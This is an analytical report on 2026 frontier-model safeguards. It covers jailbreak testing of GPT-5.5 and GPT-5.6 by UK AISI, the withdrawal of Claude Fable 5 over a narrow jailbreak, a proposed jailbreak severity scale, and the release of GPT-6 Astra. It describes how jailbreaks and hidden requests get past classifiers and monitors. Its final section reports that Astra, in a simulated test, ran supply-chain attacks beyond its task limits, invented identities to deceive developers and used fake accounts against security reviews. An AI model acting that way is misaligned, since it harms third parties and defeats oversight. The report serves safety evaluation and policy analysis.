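Four private red teams also attacked GPT-5.6 for over a month with similar inside access. OpenAI reports that before launch it mitigated everything they found. For UK AISI, it says only that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks the institute reported. OpenAI doesn't report that the institute retried those jailbreaks on the launch version and failed.

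A jailbreak had also become more dangerous since April. In a comparison UK AISI published in July, Sol completed the same 32-step network simulation in seven of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. The simulated network was smaller and simpler than a real company's. Sol never completed a second simulation with extra defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, though it reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts. A jailbroken Sol was mainly a threat to the many organisations with weak security.

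The reported times, six hours for GPT-5.5 and "within hours" for GPT-5.6, suggest no large improvement, but they are hard to compare. OpenAI doesn't say whether the testers had the same access both times, and the testers may have used what they learned from the first model. "Universal" may also have meant different things. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious request in the set, whereas OpenAI initially counted a private team's attack on GPT-5.6 as universal if it worked on several examples. OpenAI doesn't state which standard UK AISI used for GPT-5.6.

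### Fixing an attack and fixing the weakness behind it

To stop an attack, a developer collects examples of it and either trains a classifier to recognise them or adds a rule that blocks them. The developer then repeats the attack to check that it fails. OpenAI's reduction from 10% to 0% on CyberGym is this kind of result, and it shows that one attack no longer works.

The weakness is whatever allowed the attack to work. For example, a classifier might judge messages one at a time and miss harm that is spread over a conversation. If the developer blocks only one jailbreak that exploits this, the next tester can exploit the same weakness in another way. To fix it, the developer has to change how the classifier judges conversations. Anthropic made this kind of repair when it restructured its safeguards in 2025.

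New attacks on a repaired system show which kind of fix the developer made. UK AISI ran repeated rounds of these attacks and broke the safeguards every time.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of rounds, which OpenAI doesn't give. If the repairs had given the safeguards an even chance of surviving each later round, testers would still break them three more times in a row one time in eight, so a short series of successes doesn't prove that the repairs were useless. The time testers needed in each round would be more informative. A rise from two hours to 20, for example, would mean the safeguards were improving even though testers broke them every time, but OpenAI hasn't published these times.

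UK AISI, which knew how long each round had taken and how closely the attacks resembled one another, expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks. This suggests that it didn't think OpenAI had fixed the underlying weakness.

In its post about the preview, OpenAI wrote that a defence that works only against a fixed set of known attacks is not robust enough for a leading model. To strengthen the system more generally, the company added a new kind of safeguard to Sol, a classifier that monitors the model's internal activity while it composes an answer and can pause the answer for a second check. The combined system was still imperfect at launch. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber activity, compared with 94.8% in biology.

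An 80.6% detection rate may not be adequate even for attacks that take many steps, because a universal jailbreak that hides the first request from the monitor is likely to hide the next fifty as well. If each step had an independent 19.4% chance of escaping notice, three in a row would all escape less than 1% of the time, but a universal jailbreak means the chances are not independent.

Blocking a known jailbreak is still worthwhile if criminals have it or are likely to find it. UK AISI reported its jailbreaks privately, so blocking them protected the public only from attackers who would have found the same or very similar methods. The tests were at least as valuable for showing how easily someone could find another jailbreak.

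In August, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and of Luna, the smallest model in the same family, and reported using the same set of safeguards as in July. It may have retrained individual classifiers since then, but it announced no redesign with those models.

### Did the tests matter?

A defender of the releases can point out that both products were better protected after UK AISI's tests than before. OpenAI blocked or tried to block each jailbreak the institute reported. An ordinary attacker would have to find a new one without seeing the classifiers' labels, and would risk losing accounts while trying. Sol's safeguards were also stricter than its predecessors', so strict that OpenAI let users retry blocked requests on a weaker model.

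OpenAI also argues that a wide release would help defenders fix their systems before attackers got equally good tools, because in its tests GPT-5.6 was better at finding and repairing software flaws than at using them in real attacks. On this view, a universal jailbreak found by experts with inside access is a reason to improve the product, and the release decision should depend on the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

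The opposite reading is that the safeguards failed UK AISI's tests and the failure had no effect on whether OpenAI released either model. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 before the institute could check the repairs, and it launched GPT-5.6 even though the institute had told it to expect more jailbreaks of the same kind. The only known delay came at the White House's request, and no public account connects that request to the institute's findings. OpenAI has not named a result from UK AISI that would have stopped either launch.

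There is no good reason to doubt that dozens of hours of expert attacks, followed by repairs, left the models safer than they would otherwise have been. The defence is less convincing as a justification for releasing them. A company can justify releasing a model with a known weakness by arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it then needs to estimate how well its other safeguards work once someone exploits that weakness. OpenAI describes those safeguards in detail but gives no figure for how many jailbroken accounts it would catch, or how soon.

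The tenfold increase in blocking can't replace such a figure. It shows that the safeguards stop more requests that look dangerous, including some from legitimate users. But a successful jailbreak makes dangerous requests look acceptable, so a system can block ten times as many requests and still be about as easy for an expert to defeat.

GPT-5.5's launch is harder to defend than GPT-5.6's, because an evaluator was ready to test whether OpenAI's repairs worked and only a configuration problem prevented it. Holding GPT-5.6 until UK AISI found no universal jailbreak could have delayed it indefinitely, since the institute had found one in every system it had tested. OpenAI could instead have set a minimum time that the safeguards had to withstand expert attack, announced it before the first round of testing, and published how long they lasted in the final round.

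## Claude Fable 5, withdrawn over one jailbreak

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic, which had launched both models three days earlier, switched them off for every customer. The government acted after hearing of one jailbreak technique for Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, the technique only got the model to do routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

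### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic built Fable 5 for the public and strictly limited its help with cybersecurity. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer limits, only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards.

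The US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak. If they spent 3,000 of those hours looking for one, and the chance of success stayed constant, the method used earlier for the 100-hour standard gives an average time to find one of more than 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. UK AISI found one for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The comparison is loose because Anthropic doesn't say how many hours each group spent or whether the safeguards changed during testing.

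Anthropic released both models on 9 June. It said that no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, to keep easier ones narrow, and to catch successful attackers through monitoring. It required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days for this monitoring, which some disliked.

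Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic doesn't say how long this took. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on 12 June Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff and those living in the United States.

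The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for Americans too. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known case of the United States using export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

### The government's reasons

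Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained in his letter to Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Both accounts can be true, since a letter can name the feared users without describing the flaw they might use.

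Officials who spoke to reporters mostly criticised Anthropic's conduct. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who blamed the controls on the company's reaction to concerns about Fable 5. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that others told Axios Anthropic had known a jailbreak could occur and had released the model without waiting for a clearinghouse planned under that month's executive order. "They screwed us," one said. But the order's scheme was voluntary and the clearinghouse didn't exist yet, so it is hard to see which rule Anthropic had broken.

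An account in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #2* helps explain the complaint about Anthropic's reaction. According to this account, the White House first told Anthropic to take Fable 5 down, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to explain that there was nothing to fix. The government imposed the export controls when Anthropic kept the model online. If that is right, the government was responding to a refusal as well as to a jailbreak. Relations were already poor. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* reports that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of Claude.

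Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states the core of a stronger case for the order, which is that a frontier model that people can jailbreak into producing tools for cyberattacks is a national security risk in the wrong hands. Fable 5 was an unusual risk of this kind because the model behind its safeguards was Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A foreign intelligence service could put far more work into extending a narrow jailbreak than Amazon's researchers had. Officials who waited for proof that someone could extend it might not get that proof until an attack had happened.

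This would justify a short suspension while experts examined the technique, but it is weaker support for the order the government gave, which was a ban on foreign nationals. American criminals could still use the jailbreak under that ban, and a foreign agent could use an American's account. The order became a general shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals. Thezvi claims the White House knew this would happen.

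The order also covered Mythos 5, although the vetted organisations using that model already faced fewer safeguards and had little need for a jailbreak. The government may have worried that these organisations' foreign employees would pass on access or results, but it hasn't said so publicly. It also didn't explain what fix it wanted. Thezvi noted that it was probably easy to block one technique but probably impossible to block them all.

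The Geek's *Власти США требуют от Anthropic закрыть все способы обхода ограничений Fable 5*, a Russian summary of reporting by Wired, suggests that at least some officials wanted a model without jailbreaks. They reportedly said that Fable 5 could return only after Anthropic had dealt with the ways around its safeguards, and that the company should itself keep looking for jailbreaks and report them to regulators. Security experts called the demand for a model with no jailbreaks unrealistic.

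### Was it a minor jailbreak?

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. Those that could identify the same vulnerabilities included Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. All eight models tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. On this evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers no capability that they couldn't already get from cheaper tools.

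Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the report, agreed, telling The Atlantic that the behaviour looked like ordinary cyber defence, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic and White House Clash Over Fable 5 Restrictions*. She was among more than 100 security experts and technology executives who signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws, but not uniquely so, and that the order took tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

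AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks aimed at high-risk domains are still dangerous. That is true in general, because a narrow jailbreak that reliably found unknown flaws in widely used software could do more damage than a universal jailbreak of a weak model. Anthropic's defence therefore depends on its comparison with the weaker models, and showing only that the technique was narrow would add little to it.

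Anthropic doesn't say how it prompted the other models in this comparison, and a model can find a flaw much more easily if someone points it to the right part of the code. The company also described the vulnerabilities as previously known, so some may have been in the models' training data. If so, finding them again shows little about what each model could do with code nobody has examined.

Amazon's report also shows only the outputs its researchers happened to get. To find out how much the technique could unlock, testers would have to try it on software with difficult flaws that Mythos 5 can find and GPT-5.5 can't. It would be good evidence for Anthropic's view if Fable 5 still missed those flaws, but if it found them, the government's alarm would look reasonable even though the first examples were trivial. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its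 posts don't describe such a test.

Even so, the public evidence favors Anthropic's argument. Anthropic named the models that matched Fable 5, so anyone with the report could check its claim. The government hasn't published an example of dangerous output from the jailbreak. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also called the jailbreak "minor" at most, though Techzine acknowledged knowing little about the specifics.

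The order is harder to defend as a judgement about safeguards because the government treated OpenAI differently. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, yet the White House cleared that model for public release nine days after lifting the controls on Fable 5. Anthropic had argued on 12 June that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government did it consistently.

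### Whose finding was it?

There is no public evidence that a finding by UK AISI or CAISI led to the order. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5 before launch, and Anthropic says none of the testers found a universal jailbreak. The report that alarmed officials came from a private company or, according to The Decoder, from Amazon and other technology companies together.

A different government body, the National Security Agency (NSA), may have played a part. Officials told Wired that the NSA, the American signals intelligence service, had confirmed that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and that they then saw no point in arguing about how serious the problem was. The Geek's summary doesn't make clear whether the agency did this before or after 12 June. In any case, Anthropic agreed that the technique could bypass the safeguards. It disputed how much harm an attacker could do with it, which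 the NSA's confirmation doesn't settle.

According to Anthropic, researchers from CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had judged too weak to allow foreigners access to the model.

CAISI has apparently not published a statement, so the praise comes from Anthropic, which has a strong interest in it. Anthropic doesn't say how long CAISI tested, how many attacks it tried or what it compared the safeguards with. The phrase may also describe resistance to universal jailbreaks, which is consistent with an official's worry about a single technique. A short summary from CAISI giving the hours spent and the broadest jailbreak found would have been much more informative to the public.

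CAISI's work seems to have influenced the decision to lift the export controls more than the decision to impose them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls.

### The terms of return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, three days after the shutdown, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Members of Congress became involved that week. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), sent to Lutnick on 18 June, said the action appeared to be a significant new use of export control powers and raised important questions for the whole American AI industry.

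Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5. In a 26 June letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick found "appropriate safeguards" in place for "certain trusted partners" to use it. The letter listed the approved organisations in an annex and exempted their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, notes that the letter didn't address exemptions for Fable 5. The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick could change the list at any time and require licences again.

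Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. As with the GPT-5.6 preview, the government knew who would use Mythos 5, whereas anyone could open an account for Fable 5. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the model would reach people it wasn't meant for, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A list of approved organisations addresses that danger.

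The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, almost three weeks after it was withdrawn. Mythos 5 was still limited to a set of American organisations while the company negotiated wider access for its other partners. In his final letter, Lutnick tied the decision to lift the controls to promises by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a Reuters report cited by DW.

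In its own published commitments, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It will also notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the fixes for independent testing. It promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to work on a voluntary industry standard.

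These terms would probably have prevented some of the confusion in June, when Anthropic first heard of the government's evidence verbally, but not necessarily the order itself. The published commitments set no minimum severity for ordering a model offline, so Anthropic could follow them all and face the same order over the next narrow jailbreak.

### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

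In Anthropic's own comparison, Opus 4.8 was among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. So if Anthropic is right that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, the repair takes almost nothing away from them. The repair protects the public only if the technique could have got more out of Fable 5 than Amazon's researchers did, which Anthropic denies. Anthropic may still have had good reasons to make it, since the company needed the government's agreement and couldn't rule out every extension of the technique.

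The 99% figure applies to the technique in the report. Even for that technique, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts at a 1% success rate would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that in the few attempts that succeed, the model may give information too general to help an attacker. Anthropic gives no rate for modified versions of the technique, which would be a better measure of whether it had fixed the underlying weakness.

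The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how much more. Many users had complained about excessive blocking even before the shutdown.

### The safety margin

Most of that blocking was deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block even requests that are probably harmless, so that only those that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this band of blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

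Suppose, using invented numbers, that users send 100,000 requests about code in a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier with a small margin blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 1,000. A larger margin blocks 99 of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, or about 5,000. The larger margin therefore stops nine more harmful requests but also blocks about 4,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage those nine requests could do, which could be a great deal with a model as capable as Mythos 5.

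The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, harmful requests score above 70, and the classifier blocks everything above 40. A jailbreak that lowers every score by 20 points lets through requests that would otherwise have scored between 40 and 60. These all fall within the margin, so none are harmful. If the classifier blocked only requests above 70, the same jailbreak would let harmful ones through.

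Real jailbreaks may not work so evenly. A jailbreak that makes a very dangerous request look innocent can get past the margin, however wide it is. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests within the margin or sometimes ambiguous ones, from narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks. It classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that in July FAR.AI's testers also failed to find a universal jailbreak.

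After the models returned, Anthropic published the categories its classifiers are supposed to separate.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to known good users |
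| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

If Anthropic's comparison is right, most of what Amazon's researchers obtained fits the third row. The code that demonstrated an exploit may belong in the second, which includes developing exploits. Anthropic says in the same post that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, so by the company's own categories, the classifiers seem to have missed an output they were meant to block. Anthropic can still reply that Haiku 4.5 could write the same code, which makes the output harmless in practice but doesn't show that the classifier worked as intended.

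The boundary between the second and third rows is also hard for a classifier to apply. A request to look for flaws in a program may read the same whether the program has a simple mistake or one that only the best experts would notice, and often nobody knows which until the model has looked. A wide margin is one way to handle this, but it blocks some of security professionals' work, which is why some of them thought Fable 5's safeguards excessive on launch day.

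The margin makes news of a jailbreak hard for outsiders to interpret. When a developer blocks many harmless requests, testers have many chances to get past a block without reaching anything dangerous, so a more cautious company may face more reports of broken safeguards. But the company can also use the margin as an excuse, by deciding after each jailbreak that the unlocked behaviour was never dangerous. Publishing the categories makes that harder, but Anthropic published them only after the dispute over Fable 5, so nobody could use them as an agreed test in June.

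### A scale for jailbreaks

In the same July post, Anthropic proposed a way to grade jailbreaks in cybersecurity, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It was working on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
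- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

Capability gain concerns skill in cybersecurity, and ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak scores high on capability gain but low on ease if it helps even experts find difficult flaws but works only after many hours of careful prompting. If the model produces many answers and only an expert can tell which are correct, the capability gain is smaller because the attacker still needs that expertise.

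The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a severity level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is.

Assessors can use their judgement to raise the calculated level but not to lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals one critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, if the developer can't repair the weakness soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others. This rule prevents a developer from calculating a high level and then lowering it, but the developer can still choose low scores on the four axes to begin with.

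Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the scale treats time. Log4Shell was a severe vulnerability in Log4j, logging software used in a very large number of programs, and became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines that somebody jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to discover the flaw when no other tool can. The jailbreak is serious because it gives the attacker a way into systems all over the world that defenders don't know they need to protect.

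A jailbreak that gets the same answer from a model today provides no capability gain, so the level falls to CJS-0. Every scanner detects Log4Shell, and anyone can read about it without the model.

By the same logic, Anthropic has the better case in the Fable 5 dispute. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak added no capability and rates CJS-0, regardless of the other three axes. The principle is sound, although a critic could fairly remark that Anthropic, while in a dispute over a jailbreak, drafted a scale that gives that jailbreak the lowest possible level. Withdrawing a model because of something that Haiku 4.5 also does greatly harms its users without hindering attackers.

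### Criticisms and a second draft

The scale doesn't settle the disagreement between Anthropic and the government. An official who believed the technique could unlock more than Amazon had shown would score its capability gain higher, and Anthropic would still score it zero. But they would at least know what to test, and a neutral evaluator could run jailbroken Fable 5 and several weaker models on the same unfamiliar software and count the serious flaws that only Fable 5 found. The draft also sets no level at which a government should restrict a model, although Anthropic had complained that governments lacked an agreed standard for when to act.

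The scale has the same weakness as the uplift standard. It measures capability gain against existing tools, so a jailbreak's level can fall simply because a rival has released a capable model with weak safeguards. Developers could reasonably use the scale to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a falling average score would be poor evidence that the public had become safer.

The discoverability score has a similar weakness. A technique scores zero if it took months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. But someone else could still find a confidential technique independently, so a zero based on confidentiality could be badly misleading if the technique was easy to find the first time.

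Techzine criticised Anthropic's role in writing the standard, which it described as a bid to write a rulebook for the whole industry. The involvement of Amazon, whose researchers had found the jailbreak, makes the draft standard less one-sided, but Amazon also sells Anthropic's models. Anthropic invited comments from governments, academics and civil society, and opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5.

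Anthropic has apparently not published a revision of the scale since July. The closest thing to one is the Frontier Model Forum's November draft, which rates jailbreaks on nearly the same four axes. Tom's Hardware found the two documents "strikingly similar" but couldn't confirm that Anthropic, a founding member of the forum, had contributed.

The forum scores each of the four axes from zero to three. It groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of use and discovery under likelihood. It also treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. The ceiling limits how far a jailbreak that helps attackers only a little can rise in the ranking because it is broad, easy to use and public. Such a jailbreak can rise further under Anthropic's draft, which adds the four scores once capability gain is above zero.

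The forum gives its highest score for capability gain to a jailbreak that makes the model about as capable in cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. Anthropic gives its highest score to expert-level output that would have severe consequences if misused. UK AISI could apply the forum's criterion with the tests it already runs, since it often has access to the same model with and without safeguards.

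A zero also means something slightly different in the forum's draft. It means that the jailbreak adds nothing beyond what existing tools offer, but that the developer should still deal with it under its ordinary policies. A zero for the Fable 5 jailbreak would have left Anthropic with a flaw to repair and given the government little reason to take the model offline.

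## GPT-6 Astra, released at OpenAI's highest cyber risk level

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two months after the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5. It was the first model the company had rated Critical in cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. A jailbreak of Astra could therefore do more damage than one of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High.

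### Four weeks from warning to launch

OpenAI gave the first public warning on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, so it paused any internal work that used the model and didn't yet meet stricter security controls.

Further tests removed most of the doubt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's experts gave Astra a goal and the usual research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted its attack to that version in another 12 hours. It also found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control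 of a well-protected operating system in less than 12 hours.

Irregular, the security company that had tested GPT-5.5, got less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. To its credit, OpenAI did not cite this finding to argue for a lower rating.

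On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both the Critical rating and the company's conclusion that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Because the two came together, OpenAI's rule about halting development of Critical models never clearly applied. The company had already paused some work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July, it stopped certain training for two weeks, and it didn't restart its large training run until 28 August.

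The post also specified what safeguards Critical models need, which the framework had not done. OpenAI wrote that the safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra against hardened critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without being asked. UK AISI wants developers to write down this kind of requirement first. But the requirement sets no limit on residual risk, and OpenAI published it only two days before the launch, so outsiders had nothing to measure the safeguards against.

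### Different help for different users

OpenAI's case for the release depends heavily on giving some users more help than others. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* reports that the public version reviews code for security problems and writes patches, but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that someone can attack a flaw). A small group of testers got fuller access first, and vetted defenders were to get it later through Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

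OpenAI measured how often Astra completed tasks that a defender might legitimately need, under both kinds of access. It completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For cyber red-teaming, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Most people who openly ask the public version for an exploit therefore won't get one, whether they are criminals or security consultants. The figures don't show how often Astra completes disguised requests.

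Vetted access also creates a target for criminals, who may not need a jailbreak if they can take over a Daybreak Blue account. OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for, and it requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. The access is also limited. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

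OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter set of limits for accounts it considers higher risk. These limits rule out most requests that could serve either attack or defence. Its monitors also use more context for those accounts, which makes it harder to hide an attack by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. These measures apply only once OpenAI suspects a user, so a careful attacker with a new account starts under the ordinary limits. OpenAI doesn't publish how much suspicious activity it usually takes to trigger the stricter ones.

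### What the 91.5% refusal rate measures

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the most prominent number OpenAI gives for Astra's safeguards.

The test uses a fixed set of difficult prompts that OpenAI had other AI models write to get past its safeguards. The refusal rate is the share of these prompts for which the model declined to give unsafe help. OpenAI ran the test on the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the public product.

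Astra is very probably harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. As OpenAI points out, the attacks were designed to defeat earlier models, and a newer model will look better on such a test almost automatically. The exaggeration may be even larger in biology, where GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of one set of attacks and Astra refused 97.3%.

Astra might also have learned to recognise the particular attacks it saw in training. To check this, OpenAI took half the test prompts from an attacker model that it hadn't used to produce training data. The 91.5% combines both halves, so Astra's refusal rate on the unfamiliar half could be as low as 83%, if it refused every attack in the other half.

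The remaining 8.5% of attacks got past one layer, the model itself. In the public product, they would still have to get past the classifiers and monitors, so the whole system's failure rate on this fixed set should be between zero and 8.5%. If the other layers caught four out of five of these attacks, the rate would be 1.7%. But if the same prompts defeat every layer, it could stay close to 8.5%.

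Real attackers aren't limited to OpenAI's list and can keep trying, so neither figure applies to them. Almost no ordinary user attempts a jailbreak, so 8.5% is also not the share of Astra's conversations that are dangerous.

OpenAI also ran a test closer to a real attack, in which automated attackers held long conversations with the model and changed their approach after each answer. The model passed only if it resisted every attempt the attacker was allowed. Astra again did better than earlier models, although this test also covered only the model itself.

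Refusal rates also depend on who writes the requests. SecureBio tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, and it refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured 97% to 98% on its own biology attacks, testing the model without the extra safeguards. Those safeguards can hardly have made Astra more willing to help, so the two organisations must have used different kinds of requests or disagreed about which ones it should refuse.

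The system card also reports Gray Swan's estimate that an attacker has an 8.5% chance of hijacking Astra within 15 attempts by hiding instructions in material it reads, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is separate from the other 8.5% figure in the system card.

### Attacks on the complete system

Tests of Astra with its other safeguards in place are better evidence for the release decision. OpenAI's staff retried cyber jailbreaks that had worked on earlier models, then tried systematic variations of known attacks. None produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But searches for new methods found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI says it added defences against them.

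Four private red teams also attacked the system. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which stage had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria of unlocking forbidden behaviour and leaving the model able to do the work. This is the best published evidence that Astra's safeguards can withstand a skilled attacker.

OpenAI doesn't say how long the teams worked, so it is hard to tell how strong this evidence is. OpenAI also used ExploitBench to judge how capable a jailbroken model remained. That test covers flaws in a single piece of browser software, so OpenAI might have underestimated how serious a jailbreak was if it was useful mainly for other kinds of attack.

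### No published government test of the public safeguards

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a test of Astra's public safeguards against misuse, or to have said publicly whether its testers broke them or how long that took.

In August, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies to test Astra's capabilities, which is different from testing its safeguards. The system card describes jailbreak testing by OpenAI's staff, SecureBio and the four private teams, but not by any government body. AISI's list of posts up to 26 October includes one about Astra's behaviour in simulations and none about its safeguards. In December, AISI tested the capabilities of Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off.

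An unpublished test of Astra's safeguards may exist. UK AISI attacked the safeguards of both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 before launch, and OpenAI published the results in its system cards, including unfavorable ones. The institute's pause of its highest-risk cyber tests in August may have prevented a similar test of Astra, but neither UK AISI nor OpenAI has said so. The public has less government evidence about the safeguards on OpenAI's most dangerous model than about those on its two weaker predecessors.

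### An attack nobody asked for

UK AISI tested whether Astra would stay within the limits of its task. It gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools and websites, and Astra could not reach any real system. AISI based the scenario on real incidents, and in its own testing it had seen agents act against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

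Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting harmful code in software that other people use) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*. Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

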